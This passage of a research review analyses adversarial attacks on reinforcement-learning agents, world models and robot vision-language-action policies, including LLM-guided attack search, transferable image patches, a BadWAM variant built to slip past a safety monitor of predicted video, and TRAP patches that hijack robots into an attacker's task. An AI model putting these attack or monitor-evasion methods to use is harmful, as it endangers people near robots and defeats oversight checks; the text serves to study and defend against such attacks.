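The fine-tuning stage starts by training a network to identify which of the victim's decisions matter. At each step, the network either keeps the victim's action or replaces it with a random one. The network is trained to lower the victim's return while replacing between 20 and 40 actions per episode. The states where it replaces an action count as critical.

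The researchers tested the choice of states by forcing the victim to take random actions at critical states and at the same number of randomly chosen states. The table gives the victim's failure rate.

| Task | No forced actions | Randomly chosen states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 51% | 83% |
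| Highway merge | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Highway exit | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Highway cut-in | 41% | 46% | 68% |

This is a cleaner test of timing than the Atari comparisons, because only the moments of attack differ. The network needed no hand-written damage measure, but it did need the victim's return and, during training, the ability to override the victim's actions. ARCS otherwise assumes an attacker who can't alter those actions, so this stage requires a copy of the victim for training.

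In sumo, the victim failed in 65% of bouts with no forced actions, which equals ARCS's success rate against it. Unless the two tests used different opponents or counted draws differently, ARCS did not make the victim more likely to fail.

During fine-tuning, the attacker earns a bonus only when the next state is critical. Two further networks predict the victim's next observation and next action. The bonus is ΔA − ΔO, where ΔA is the difference between the predicted and actual action and ΔO is the same difference for the observation. It is meant to reward moves that change the victim's action a lot but its observation only a little.

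But both predictions already account for the attacker's latest move. If the networks predicted a deterministic victim perfectly, both differences would be zero no matter how damaging the move was. The bonus therefore rewards moves after which the victim acts unexpectedly, which makes it similar to the exploration terms in IMAP. It raised success rates by 3 to 8 points across all the methods and tasks. Because the researchers compared each attacker with its own earlier version, some of that gain may come from the additional training.

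### Searching over attacks on world-model agents

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best way to add noise to images, rather than changing what an opponent learns to do, as ARCS does. It mainly attacks DreamerV3 agents, which compress what they see into an internal state and learn to predict how that state will change. Testing each new setting requires running the agent through whole episodes, so trying every combination would take too long.

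A configuration specifies the type of attack, the budget ε, the number of optimization steps and restarts, a step-size parameter, a random seed and a rule for dividing effort between frames. There are five types:

- APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They differ in the loss they increase.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the policy across the boundary between two actions.
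- Square Attack tries random square patches and needs no gradients.
- PhysCond-WMA was designed for world models.

One of the two rules for dividing effort uses more steps and a larger budget on frames where the victim strongly prefers one action. This is a softer version of the rule from Lin and colleagues, who used the preference gap to decide when to attack.

The search looks for the configuration c with the highest utility:

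U(c) = D + 0.25F − 0.15 log(1 + T) − 0.05V

D is the drop in return, (J_clean − J_adv) / (|J_clean| + 1), where J_clean and J_adv are the average returns without and with the attack. F is the share of actions that the noise changes, T is the time the evaluation takes, and V measures how much the attacked return varies between episodes. If a Pong agent's score falls from 20 to −21, D is 41/21, or about 1.95. A value of D above 1 means the attacked agent had a negative score.

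This formula is the same for every task, but its weights are a choice. With natural logarithms, doubling a long evaluation time lowers the utility by about 0.10, as much as reducing the damage by 10 percentage points, so a quick attack can win over a more harmful one. In 13 of the 26 Atari games, a losing type of attack caused a larger drop than the winner. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, PhysCond-WMA caused a drop of 0.837, but APGD-CE won with 0.697. The reported drops therefore underestimate the worst case.

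### Starting from settings that worked elsewhere

WMAttack keeps a memory of configurations from earlier tasks. For a new task, it first runs the agent without an attack and condenses its internal states, predicted states, actions and rewards into a summary ψ. It then finds the K stored summaries most similar to ψ and builds a starting distribution over configurations:

q₀(c) = (1 − λ) q_base(c) + λ Σ αᵢ δ(c = cᵢ)

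Here q_base is a general starting distribution, and cᵢ is the configuration stored with the i-th similar task. The weight αᵢ increases with the task's similarity and with how well cᵢ worked on it, and δ puts all its probability on cᵢ. λ sets how much weight remembered settings get, and at λ = 0.5 they get half the probability.

A small language model then proposes new configurations based on the results so far. It might take a configuration that did well and raise ε or add steps. Short runs screen the proposals, and longer runs check the most promising ones.

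The argument for retrieval uses the same arithmetic as random sampling. If each proposal has probability p of being a strong attack, a batch of b proposals contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ. With eight proposals, raising p from 5% to 20% increases that probability from 34% to 83%. Guo and colleagues prove that feedback increases p when it points towards a distribution that favors strong attacks more than the current one does, but whether it points that way has to be tested empirically.

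### Results on Atari and DeepMind Control

WMAttack was compared with random search and with a version of Claudini, a system in which a language model improves attacks using feedback from earlier attempts. This version uses feedback but has no memory of other tasks. Square Attack was too slow for the Atari runs, so the search there covered four attack types.

| Suite | Search method | Mean drop | Actions changed | Utility | Minutes |
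|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | Random | 0.446 | 38% | −0.163 | 73 |
| | Feedback only | 0.497 | 40% | −0.132 | 77 |
| | WMAttack | 1.034 | 66% | 0.430 | 106 |
| 20 DeepMind Control tasks | Random | 0.352 | 72% | −0.123 | 59 |
| | Feedback only | 0.319 | 71% | −0.137 | 55 |
| | WMAttack | 0.682 | 80% | 0.174 | 120 |

WMAttack caused the largest drop in reward in 24 of the 26 games and 18 of the 20 control tasks. In Freeway and the pendulum task, none of the methods changed the reward, probably because the policies earned none even before the attack. WMAttack's noise still changed about half of their actions.

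Private Eye inflates the Atari average. The drop there was 7.146, so the attacked score was negative and more than six times the size of the normal score. Without this game, the average drops are 0.79 for WMAttack, 0.42 for the feedback-only search and 0.41 for random search. The medians over all 26 games are 0.81, 0.37 and 0.31, so WMAttack's lead doesn't depend on Private Eye. Without that game, feedback alone did only marginally better than random search on average, and on the control tasks it did slightly worse.

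The Atari result, a mean drop of 1.034, also comes from the best of six language models. With the other five, the mean drop ranged from 0.715 to 0.916, and larger models were not consistently better. Even the lowest of these drops beat both baselines, but 1.034 is somewhat optimistic for a user who picks a model in advance.

WMAttack took 38% longer than the feedback-only search on Atari and about twice as long as random search on the control tasks. The extra time probably doesn't explain its lead. With APGD-CE on Atari, its average best utility was 0.52 after two configurations, while random search had reached only 0.20 after eight. The memory didn't help in every case. With FAB on Atari and Square Attack on the control tasks, WMAttack was still behind both baselines after eight configurations. The comparison also leaves out the time spent on the earlier tasks that filled the memory.

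Part of the lead may simply come from larger noise. The utility formula doesn't penalize a large ε, so a search that maximizes utility tends to raise it. In 14 of the 26 games, WMAttack's best configuration had a budget of at least 20/255. Six of these exceeded the published upper limit of 20, although Guo and colleagues say that all the methods searched the same range. A random search picks large budgets only some of the time. Running APGD-CE at the largest budget in every game would show how much the search adds beyond using a large budget.

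### How much the memory contributes

Guo and colleagues also tested WMAttack on Atari with the memory, the feedback or both removed. Each pair of figures below is the mean drop in the first round followed by the final mean drop.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 0.687 / 0.615 | 0.744 / 0.645 |
| With feedback | 0.445 / 0.349 | 0.770 / 0.665 |

They emphasize the bottom row, where the memory raises the first-round drop from 0.445 to 0.770. With feedback on, the memory gave a larger final drop in 85 of 104 pairs of game and attack type. But feedback without the memory did much worse than having neither, so the gain in the bottom row is measured from an unusually low baseline. In the top row, the memory adds only 0.057 in the first round and 0.030 at the end.

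Together, the two components raised the average final drop over the 104 pairs from 0.615 to 0.665, or about 8%. A single result as extreme as the one in Private Eye would add 0.069 to the average, more than the whole difference.

The final drops are also smaller than the first-round drops in every version. Choosing the best of several short, noisy runs favors lucky ones, so longer runs would then give lower figures. This may explain the whole difference, but the later rounds still show no visible gain.

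More surprisingly, the version with neither component did well. Its final drop of 0.615, averaged over all four attack types, including the weak ones, exceeds the 0.446 that random search achieved with the winning type in each game. Some other part of the system, perhaps its default settings, must account for much of the lead over random search.

### New tuning for every task

APGD-CE was the winning attack type in 17 of the 26 Atari games, while FAB won in 14 of the 20 control tasks and only two of the games. The best configurations all used a budget of 10/255 on the control tasks, but their budgets ranged from 8/255 to 26/255 on Atari. A memory filled on Atari might therefore give a search on the control tasks a poor start. Guo and colleagues report no experiment that started a search in one suite with settings from the other, so their results support, at most, retrieval between tasks in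 the same suite.

WMAttack also caused mean drops between 0.397 and 0.621 on three other world-model agents, DreamerV2, TD-MPC2 and IRIS. These runs had no baselines, so they show that the procedure works on other victims but not that it beats a simpler search. The average time on IRIS was almost 14 hours. The runs don't test whether noise made for one world model also harms another.

WMAttack and ARCS both transfer a method and tune it afresh for each task. WMAttack's memory carries over settings such as the attack type and the number of steps, but the attack computes new noise for every frame. ARCS carries over only its procedure and prompt templates, and trains a new opponent for each game. Neither set of experiments tested perturbation transfer.

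ARCS also needs more human knowledge than WMAttack. For a new game, someone using ARCS has to explain the observations, the rules and what good play looks like. WMAttack needs only image observations, a return, access to the victim and general choices such as the range of budgets. Both need many trial runs against the victim.

Retrieval also depends on similar victims being vulnerable to similar settings, but Andam and colleagues found little overlap in settings even between victims trained for the same task. The findings may be compatible, because WMAttack's main victims all used the same training algorithm, while Andam and colleagues varied the defence. If so, a victim's training could predict which attack settings work better than its task does, and a memory built on ordinary agents might help little against defended ones.

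## Attacks on world models and vision-language robot policies

The WMAttack experiments did not test whether perturbations transfer. Several other studies from 2026 did, using both Dreamer agents and the large pretrained models that researchers now use to control robot arms. Many of these robot models contain the same pretrained image-processing network, so an altered image that corrupts the network's output might disrupt every model that uses it.

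### From images and instructions to actions

A Dreamer agent uses an encoder network to compress each new image, then combines the output with its memory of earlier images and actions to form its internal state. An actor network uses that state to choose an action, and a critic network uses it to estimate future reward. The actor trains on the world model's predictions.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the banana". Its vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, which a second network converts into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model processes these vectors together with the instruction, and a final component turns the result into movements of the robot's arm and gripper. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, combines two pretrained vision encoders. A world-action model (WAM) is similar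 but also learns to predict future video, so developers usually build it on a pretrained video model.

Dreamer agents learn from reward, whereas VLAs typically learn by imitating recorded demonstrations (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026, *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*), although developers train some of them further with reinforcement learning. Results for VLAs and WAMs therefore add to the evidence on reinforcement learning policies but can't replace it. An imitation-trained model has no reward for the attacker to reverse, so most attackers try to change its actions or its encoder's output.

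### The same task with a different Dreamer agent

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four agents from the Dreamer family that differ mainly in how they learn to represent images. They used FGSM and PGD with five different aims:

- Policy divergence changes the probabilities of the agent's actions as much as possible.
- Policy entropy makes the choice of action more random.
- Value suppression lowers the critic's estimate of future reward.
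- Latent drift moves the internal state away from its normal value.
- Dynamics consistency widens the gap between the state inferred from the image and the state that the world model predicted.

When the attacker had full access to the victim, value suppression did the most damage in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task, and the policy entropy attack did the most in 28. The actor doesn't use the critic's output to select actions, so value suppression must work through the internal state that both networks use.

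The agent's memory also makes early attacks worse. On four DeepMind Control tasks, the R2-Dreamer agent averaged 52% of the maximum score when the attacker altered every frame. It averaged 71% when the attacker altered only the first half of the episode and 78% when only the second half. When the attacker altered every fourth frame, it averaged 93%, so enough clean images can correct the memory.

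To test transfer, the researchers computed noise on one agent and showed the same noisy images to the other three. They used a single task, Reacher Easy, in which a jointed arm must reach a target. They measured loss as 1 minus the average share of the maximum score, over noise budgets from 0 to 0.16. Noise from Dreamer-InfoNCE caused a loss of 0.76 to 0.77, and noise from the original Dreamer caused 0.55 to 0.56. Both sets of victims included R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-Pro, so the gap reflects the source of the noise more than the choice of victims.

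Some of these losses would occur with any noise, since random noise alone caused an average loss of about 0.2 for three of the agents and 0.4 for Dreamer-Pro across ten control tasks. The largest budget is also high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of about 41 brightness steps, while many of the Atari attacks used less than one.

Value suppression and policy entropy transferred best, and dynamics consistency transferred worst. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that the first two exploit weaknesses that depend less on the individual agent. But those two attacks were also the strongest overall when applied directly, which may be why they caused more damage after transfer. Dividing each transferred loss by the corresponding direct loss would help separate the two explanations.

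Each agent trains its own encoder, so shared pretrained weights can't explain this transfer, but the agents share a task, a general design and a training procedure. Differences in design can still block some attacks. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), an attack on predicted dynamics worked on three world models but not on R2-Dreamer, whose dynamics predictor receives no direct input from the image.

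### Model variants built on the same video model

Much of the work on robot models uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles objects such as bowls and plates. Its 40 tasks are divided into four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacked three variants of one WAM on all 40 tasks. The first outputs only actions, the second predicts video and actions together, and the third (IDM) predicts the future and then derives its actions from that prediction.

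Their attacker sees the model's outputs but not its weights. Whenever the robot plans its next movements, the attacker tests small changes to the camera image and measures how far the planned movements shift. If J is the size of that shift, δ the current noise and u a random pattern, the attacker estimates the gradient from pairs of trials:

[J(δ + cu) − J(δ − cu)] / 2c · u

where c is a small constant. A second version of the attack also penalizes changes in the predicted video, to avoid alerting a safety monitor that checks the robot's predictions. It had only a modest effect on stealth. In a comparison at similar attack strength, it reduced the change in predicted video by about 7%.

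The table shows the victim's success rate on LIBERO. "Transferred" noise came from the source variant, and "direct" noise came from the victim itself.

| Attack's aim | Source → victim | No attack | Random noise | Transferred | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change actions | Action-only → joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| Change actions | IDM → joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 65.4% | 61.5% |
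| Change actions | Joint → IDM | 98.4% | 75.2% | 70.8% | 66.1% |
| Change actions, preserve video | IDM → joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 65.0% | 63.0% |
| Change actions, preserve video | Joint → IDM | 98.4% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 67.0% |

The transferred attacks were only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points weaker than the direct ones, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the variants share a weakness. However, random noise within the same limit accounts for most of the damage. Direct attacks removed 8.0 to 9.5 points more than noise did, and transferred attacks removed 3.9 to 6.9 more, so between about half and three quarters of the attack's effect beyond noise transferred.

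Even that comparison may overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the random baseline draws each pixel's change uniformly between the limits, so the average size of its changes is only half the maximum. Random noise with the same average size as the attack's changes would be a better control.

This experiment changed only the model variant, not the tasks. All three variants started from the same pretrained video model, so the experiment tested transfer between closely related models.

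### A patch computed from the encoder alone

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, provide the strongest evidence that a shared encoder can carry an attack from one model to another. They computed an adversarial patch, a small square of altered pixels, using only a public encoder and six images from a single task. They never queried a robot model or used a reward. For an encoder E, they chose the patch that maximizes the average of

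‖E(patched image) − E(original image)‖₁

and then left it unchanged in the same place throughout every episode. It covered about 6.5% of the input.

The patch reduced the success rate of FastWAM, a world-action model, from 97.65% to 0% across all 40 LIBERO tasks. A random patch of the same size and position left it at 81.45%. The same patch, unchanged, cut the success rates of two versions of another model, DreamWAM, from almost 98% to 1.45% and 1.00%. The attack therefore lost little strength when the tasks or the downstream model changed.

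Lu, Jiang and colleagues also traced how a small patch could affect the whole image. An attention layer in the encoder lets each part of the image draw information from the others. The share of the change lying outside the patch area rose from less than 1% before this layer to about 71% after it. For a random patch, the share stayed below 1%. Restoring the normal attention weights or the values they carry removed most of the effect.

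The change was also nearly the same across tasks, so the downstream models received almost the same false signal in every scene. The changes in different tasks had a median similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, while the original encoded images had a similarity of 0.37.

Patches made for models with other encoders had much less effect. Two kinds of patch made on VLAs left FastWAM with success rates of 76.55% and 75.85%, about five points below its rate with a random patch. This fits the shared-encoder explanation, but the VLA patches were also optimized for different objectives. Testing the TAPDreamer patch on a WAM with a different encoder would isolate the encoder's role.

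Encoders may not need identical weights for an attack to transfer. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, compared the visual features of two VLAs on the same images and found that a linear map from one to the other explained about 65% of the variation. If A is that map and a patch changes the source model's features by Δz, the victim's features must change by at least

σ_min(A)‖Δz‖₂ − ε_E

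where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector and ε_E limits how much the unexplained part can change. A large change in the source model then forces a change in the victim, provided σ_min(A) isn't close to zero. That condition is demanding, because the models' features seem to share only a small set of directions and A may almost erase changes in the others. The bound also doesn't show that the resulting change will make the robot fail.

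Korkmaz's Atari experiments couldn't separate shared features from similar networks. With a public encoder, researchers can test the shared component on its own.

### Keeping the patch and changing the task suite

Patches may also work across tasks because the robot itself appears in nearly every image, whatever object it has to move. Wang and colleagues optimized seven kinds of patch on LIBERO's Spatial suite and applied them to OpenVLA on the other three suites. OpenVLA's success rate was at most 10% with every kind of patch.

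In some cases, the patch produced features like those of a robot, as if a second arm had entered the scene. Another attack suppressed the features of the real arm. Wang and colleagues base a defence on this. Joint sensors show where the arm should appear in the image, so a large difference between that position and the one the visual features suggest is a sign of an attack.

Transfer between models can be much less even. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) optimized the surface pattern of a plate or bowl to push a robot's arm upwards. Patterns made for the VLA π0.5 cut OpenVLA's success rate from its normal 80% to 84% down to between 26% and 61%. Patterns made for OpenVLA left π0.5 at 92% to 97%, close to its normal 97% to 99%.

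Much of this asymmetry comes from how fragile each victim is. An unoptimized random pattern on the bowl in the Spatial suite cut OpenVLA's success rate from 84% to 53% but barely affected π0.5. In the same setting, OpenVLA's success rate fell to 25% with a pattern made for it, 24% with one from the Goal suite and 26% with one from π0.5. A perturbation can therefore look highly transferable because the victim is fragile, even if the perturbation doesn't exploit a weakness that the source and victim share.

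### Making the robot do something else

An attacker needs more control to make a robot perform a particular action than to make it fail. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies VLAs that produce an intermediate plan before moving, such as a list of subtasks, a path or a box around the target object. Its patch makes the model plan for the attacker's goal without changing the user's instruction. For example, the robot might pick up a knife when the user asked for a carrot.

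The success rate counts only trials in which the robot completes the attacker's task. For the model MolmoAct, it fell from 48% to 18% when the researchers moved patches from a version fine-tuned on extra robot data to the original pretrained version. For InstructVLA, it fell from 33% to 9% when they moved patches from a version that doesn't receive the robot's joint state to one that does. Random patches had success rates of 1% and 3% on these models in the main experiments, so the moved patches still gave the attacker some control.

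The transferred patches mostly lost their ability to steer InstructVLA. The researchers scored each movement from −1 (matching the path for the user's task) to 1 (matching the path for the attacker's). The average fell from 0.16 to −0.17 after transfer, so the robot's movements were on average closer to the user's task than to the attacker's.

The transfer test used the same robot benchmark and changed only the trained version of MolmoAct and the input configuration of InstructVLA. Even these small changes reduced the attack's success by more than 60%.

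### Moving a defence between task suites

If different robot policies share a weakness in their encoders, one repair might protect several of them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this with a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT. They trained the encoder of a policy for the Spatial suite to resist patches, then subtracted its original weights from the new ones. Adding the difference to the encoder of another policy gives

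θ_target + (θ_robust − θ_original)

with no further training of the target policy. The targets were separately trained policies for the Goal and Long suites, so both the policy and the task suite changed. The attack came from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and placed a patch in each of the robot's two camera views.

| Target suite | Encoder | No attack | Original patches | Patches remade for the defended policy |
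|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 97.2% | 22.2% | – |
| Goal | With change from Spatial | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% |
| Goal | With combined change | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long | Original | 93.2% | 10.0% | – |
| Long | With change from Spatial | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Long | With combined change | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

The combined change averages the updates from Spatial and Object, then scales the result up to their usual size. Averaging without rescaling worked less well because the two updates pointed in very different directions and partly canceled each other out.

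The last column, which uses remade patches, is the more demanding test. The attacker made the original patches for the undefended policy, so almost any change to that policy's encoder might weaken them. Against the remade patches, the encoder change from Spatial kept about three quarters of its benefit on Goal but only about two fifths on Long.

Protection also depended on the attacks used to train the source policy. On the standard OpenVLA, a defence trained on one kind of patch left success rates of 2.0% on Goal and 0.8% on Long against another kind, which disrupts the model's attention. With source policies from a defence designed for attention attacks, the rates rose to 71.8% and 43.2%. Adding the difference also makes sense only if the encoders have the same architecture and initial weights.

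These results suggest that policies for different tasks have similar weaknesses in their encoders when those encoders come from the same model. They don't show that a defence for one encoder would help a robot that uses a different one.

### Why some attacks keep their strength

The studies changed different things, and they also scored success differently.

| Study | What the researchers moved | What changed | What stayed the same | Measure |
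|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ARB4WM* | Noise | Agent | Task and general design | Loss of score |
| *BadWAM* | Noise | Model variant | Tasks and pretrained video model | Robot completes its task |
| *TAPDreamer* | Patch | Task, suite and model | Encoder and benchmark | Robot completes its task |
| *TRAP* | Patch | Trained version or input configuration | Model family | Robot completes the attacker's task |
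| *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* | Defence | Policy and suite | Initial encoder and benchmark | Robot completes its task under attack |

How well an attack transfers depends on what it has to achieve, not only on how similar the source and victim models are. TRAP's patches lost most of their effect when moved between closely related models, while TAPDreamer kept nearly all of its effect on models with different ways of generating actions. TAPDreamer only has to disturb the shared encoder's output enough to make the robot fail, which can happen in many ways. TRAP has to produce one particular plan and the movements to carry it out, so small differences in how the victim processes the encoder's output can ruin the attack.

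The scoring adds to this difference. If a transferred patch made the robot drop its object and stop, BadWAM would count a successful attack and TRAP would count a failure. TRAP's 18% therefore doesn't mean the robot did what the user wanted in the other 82% of trials. The studies would be easier to compare if they reported how often the robot completed the user's task, the attacker's task, or neither.

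Attack results also depend on the size of the disturbance. BadWAM changed each pixel by at most about 8 brightness steps, while TAPDreamer could set the pixels in its patch to any value. Shrinking the patch from 3.96% to 3.35% of the input raised FastWAM's success rate from 3.85% to 65.60%, so a modest reduction in size can make a highly transferable patch look weak.

### Physical robots and a second benchmark

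Some of these attacks also worked on real robot arms. On an SO-101 arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, the same TAPDreamer patch cut FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0% and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. This is direct evidence that the attack transfers between models on a physical robot, though only for one task with 50 trials per condition.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested printed patches on a real robot running GraspVLA. With a patch lying uncovered on the table, the robot completed the attacker's task in 5 of 15 trials. When they used the patch as a tablecloth with objects on top, it did so in 19 of 50 trials, or 17 of 50 with a less conspicuous design. The patches were made for GraspVLA, so these trials show that the attack can work in the real world but don't test whether it transfers to other models.

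The reusable defence had a smaller effect on a physical robot than in simulation. Printed patches cut average success on four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%. Combined updates from two other tasks raised it to 45.8%, while single updates raised it only to 27.5%.

None of these studies tested a perturbation made on one robot benchmark on another. Lu, Jiang and colleagues also reduced FastWAM's success to 0% on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, but they made a new patch for that benchmark. The new patch lowered the success of another model, Motus, to 10.6%, compared with 82.4% for a random patch. Li and colleagues reran their attack on RoboTwin with the same noise limit and number of queries. It lowered success by 7 to 18 points, compared with 32 to 53 on LIBERO.

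Both results are evidence that the attack method transfers. Transferring a perturbation between these benchmarks would be harder, because LIBERO's input combines two camera views side by side and RoboTwin's combines three in a different layout. Changing only a patch's position can make it fail. When the researchers moved the LIBERO patch to another corner of the same camera view, FastWAM's success rate returned to between 93.5% and 95.0%.

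## Where environment knowledge enters and what a cross-benchmark test requires

The LIBERO patch failed when placed in another corner of the image, and every other attack in this literature also depends on some detail of its setting. The table compares thirteen of these attacks. In the last column, "method" means researchers reran the procedure on a new target, while "noise", "patch" and "opponent" mean they reused the finished attack.

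| Attack | Access to the victim | Knowledge a person supplied | Redone for a new target | Farthest target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM noise | Its gradient, or a substitute policy's | Norm and budget | Noise for every screen | Noise: same game, other algorithm and network layout. Method: DeepMind Control |
| Korkmaz's directions | None, only an ordinary policy for some Atari game | Length of the noise | Nothing | Noise: a robust policy for another Atari game |
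| Preference gap | Gradient and action probabilities | A threshold for each game | Threshold and noise | Method: driving, with seven fixed steering settings |
| Critical point attack | Network and training data | A danger score and threshold for each task | Danger score and prediction model | Method: Atari and driving |
| Antagonist | Gradient and reward | Cap on strikes | Antagonist | Method: Atari and MuJoCo |
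| SA-RL | Reward | Budget for each task | Adversary | Method: several MuJoCo tasks, with little effect on Atari |
| PA-AD | Gradient and reward | Budget for each task | Director | Method: Atari and MuJoCo |
| MuJoCo opponents | Games against it | Rules and roles that favor disruption | Opponent | Opponent: a closely related runner. Method: other MuJoCo games |
| Bystanders | A shared environment and the final result | Ways to fail, or only the result | Bystanders | Method: StarCraft II and driving |
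| Cyclic attack in Go | Queries to its network | Passing rule and Go-specific inputs | Adversary | Opponent: two other Go programs, in a few games |
| ARCS | Its observations, and a copy for fine-tuning | Variables, rules and advice on good play | Reward and opponent | Method: MuJoCo games and driving |
| WMAttack | Network and returns | Search range and utility weights | Search and noise | Method: Atari and DeepMind Control |
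| TAPDreamer patch | A public image encoder | Patch size and position | Nothing, while the encoder and image layout stay the same | Patch: other tasks and another robot model. Method: RoboTwin |

In the table, only methods transferred from one benchmark to another, not any particular noise, patch or trained opponent. The last column also reflects what researchers chose to test, so a nearby target may mean that nobody tried a more distant one.

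Attacks that need less human input tend to need more simulation. The critical point attack needs a person to write a description of danger, while the antagonist attack needs no such description but trains for millions of frames.

### Why attackers use rules of thumb

An exact search over timing is infeasible even when the attacker may strike only a few times. A 400-step driving episode allows about 83 billion ways to place five strikes, not counting the choice of noise. A threshold on the victim's preferences needs only one comparison per step.

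Predicted reward is a poor guide for a short search, and attackers that learn from the actual reward can struggle with large observations. Sun and colleagues, who designed PA-AD, mention an earlier method that compresses each screen into a few features and then trains an adversary on those. They point out that choosing the features takes expert knowledge, so a person's understanding of the game enters when the features are chosen instead.

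Practice also takes time and, outside a simulator, equipment. Wu and colleagues list a low number of queries as a requirement for practical attacks. If someone tells the attacker in advance that a car should stay near the middle of the road, the attacker can learn with thousands fewer crashes.

Publication habits add to the incentive. Of the 24 attack papers that Wu and colleagues tabulate, at least seven used Pong and only three covered both Atari and MuJoCo. A researcher can easily write a danger score for each of three tasks, but would look for a more general method if they had to cover fifty.

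### Identical preferences, opposite damage

An altered observation affects the victim's action through the victim's network. The effect of that action on the return depends only on the environment, as Sun and colleagues note. A rule based only on the victim's preferences uses no direct information about the environment.

Two small, hypothetical driving environments differ only in which of two junctions has a cliff. In both, a car passes junction A and then junction B, and should go straight on at each. A wrong turn at one junction leads off the cliff, while a wrong turn at the other leads to a slightly longer road that rejoins the route. The victim gives going straight a probability of 0.95 at A and 0.60 at B, with the rest assigned to the turn. It always takes its most probable action, so without an attack it drives perfectly and earns 10. The attacker can force one wrong turn per episode.

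| | Preference gap | Return after a strike, cliff at A | Return after a strike, cliff at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike at A | 0.90 | 0 | 9 |
| Strike at B | 0.20 | 9 | 0 |

A rule that strikes when the gap exceeds 0.8 attacks at A in both environments, and the victim loses 10 points in one and 1 point in the other. Striking where the victim is unsure swaps these losses. If the attacker chooses between the two by coin toss, the expected loss is 5.5 points in each environment. No rule based on these preferences alone can guarantee a higher expected loss in both, because the preferences are identical in the two environments.

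Choosing which wrong action to force has the same problem. If the junction has three roads, always forcing the victim's least preferred one could send it on a harmless detour while the middle choice leads off the cliff, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues' counterexample to the heuristic of lowering the probability of the victim's best action works for any victim policy, given suitable rewards.

Rules of this kind can still work well in practice, because the victim trained in the environment and its preferences carry some information about it. A good DQN, for example, would rarely be nearly indifferent between actions at the edge of a cliff. But the argument shows that such rules can't guarantee success. For that, an attacker needs information about the consequences of actions, which can come from a person's description, a model of the environment or practice in it.

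Some evidence suggests that the environment matters this much for real models. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* tested the same two attacks on several world models, and two of them, Dino WM and Le WM, were most vulnerable in a task called Wall. The paper suggests that Push-T is harder to attack because the attacker has to distort the predicted motion of both the agent and a T-shaped block.

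### Knowledge of the target in a security test

Real attackers choose a target and study it. A company that wants to know how its car controller could fail should therefore give its testers everything known about roads, cars and that controller. Withholding this knowledge to keep the attack general would make the controller look safer than it is.

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* criticizes earlier adversarial opponents because their designers used the same general objective in every task, which can miss the weaknesses of a particular victim.

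In the driving simulator, the critical point attack's large lead over the preference gap comes partly from knowing that leaving the road is dangerous, and the experiment can't show how much of that lead would remain on another task. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about robot arms, where attacks designed for one task may need detailed knowledge of its objects and so transfer poorly.

A specialized attack can also fail without the tester noticing. If the tester reuses a danger score or threshold in a new environment and the victim's return stays high, the return alone doesn't show whether the victim is robust or the score or threshold is wrong for that environment.

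The safety of a single system depends on the most damaging attack against it, however the designer found that attack. But a claim about an attack method, or about learned policies in general, needs a test in which the designer could not adapt the attack to the target.

### Freezing the attack before the test

Researchers who design learning algorithms have long had to separate tuning from testing. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) used five Atari games to tune and refine its methods, then tested them on 50 games drawn at random from 123 suitable ones.

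An attack designer could do the same but hold out whole suites, because Atari games share a screen format and similar controls. The designer might develop an attack on ten Atari games, publish the code with every threshold, and have someone else run it on DeepMind Control and a driving simulator. The attack could still include automated tuning, but the search procedure would also be fixed in advance, and its trial runs on the new tasks would count toward the attacker's allowance.

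Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a less demanding test for learning algorithms. It has four steps:

1. Run every setting a few times in every environment.
2. Convert the scores to a common scale.
3. Choose the single setting with the best average.
4. Run that setting many more times in each environment.

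In an example with six small environments, a neural-network version of Q-learning seemed reliable when tuned separately for each one. With a single setting for all six, it did worse than random actions in Cliffworld and Lunar Lander. Choosing a new threshold or budget for every game could hide similar failures in attack papers. Using a single setting can't replace testing on held-out tasks, however, because the setting is still chosen on the environments used for the reported results.

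Their common scale rates each run by the share of recorded runs in the same environment that scored lower. If it were applied to attacks, a score of 0.9 would mean more damage than 90% of the attack runs on that task. This avoids averaging Atari points with the distances that MuJoCo robots cover, but adding weak attacks to the pool would raise the other attacks' scores.

In the same work, Patterson and colleagues show that a small experiment can easily rank algorithms incorrectly. They first ran four algorithms 250 times per setting to establish the correct order, then simulated papers with fewer runs. The table gives the share of simulated papers with an incorrect order.

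| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| CliffWorld | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
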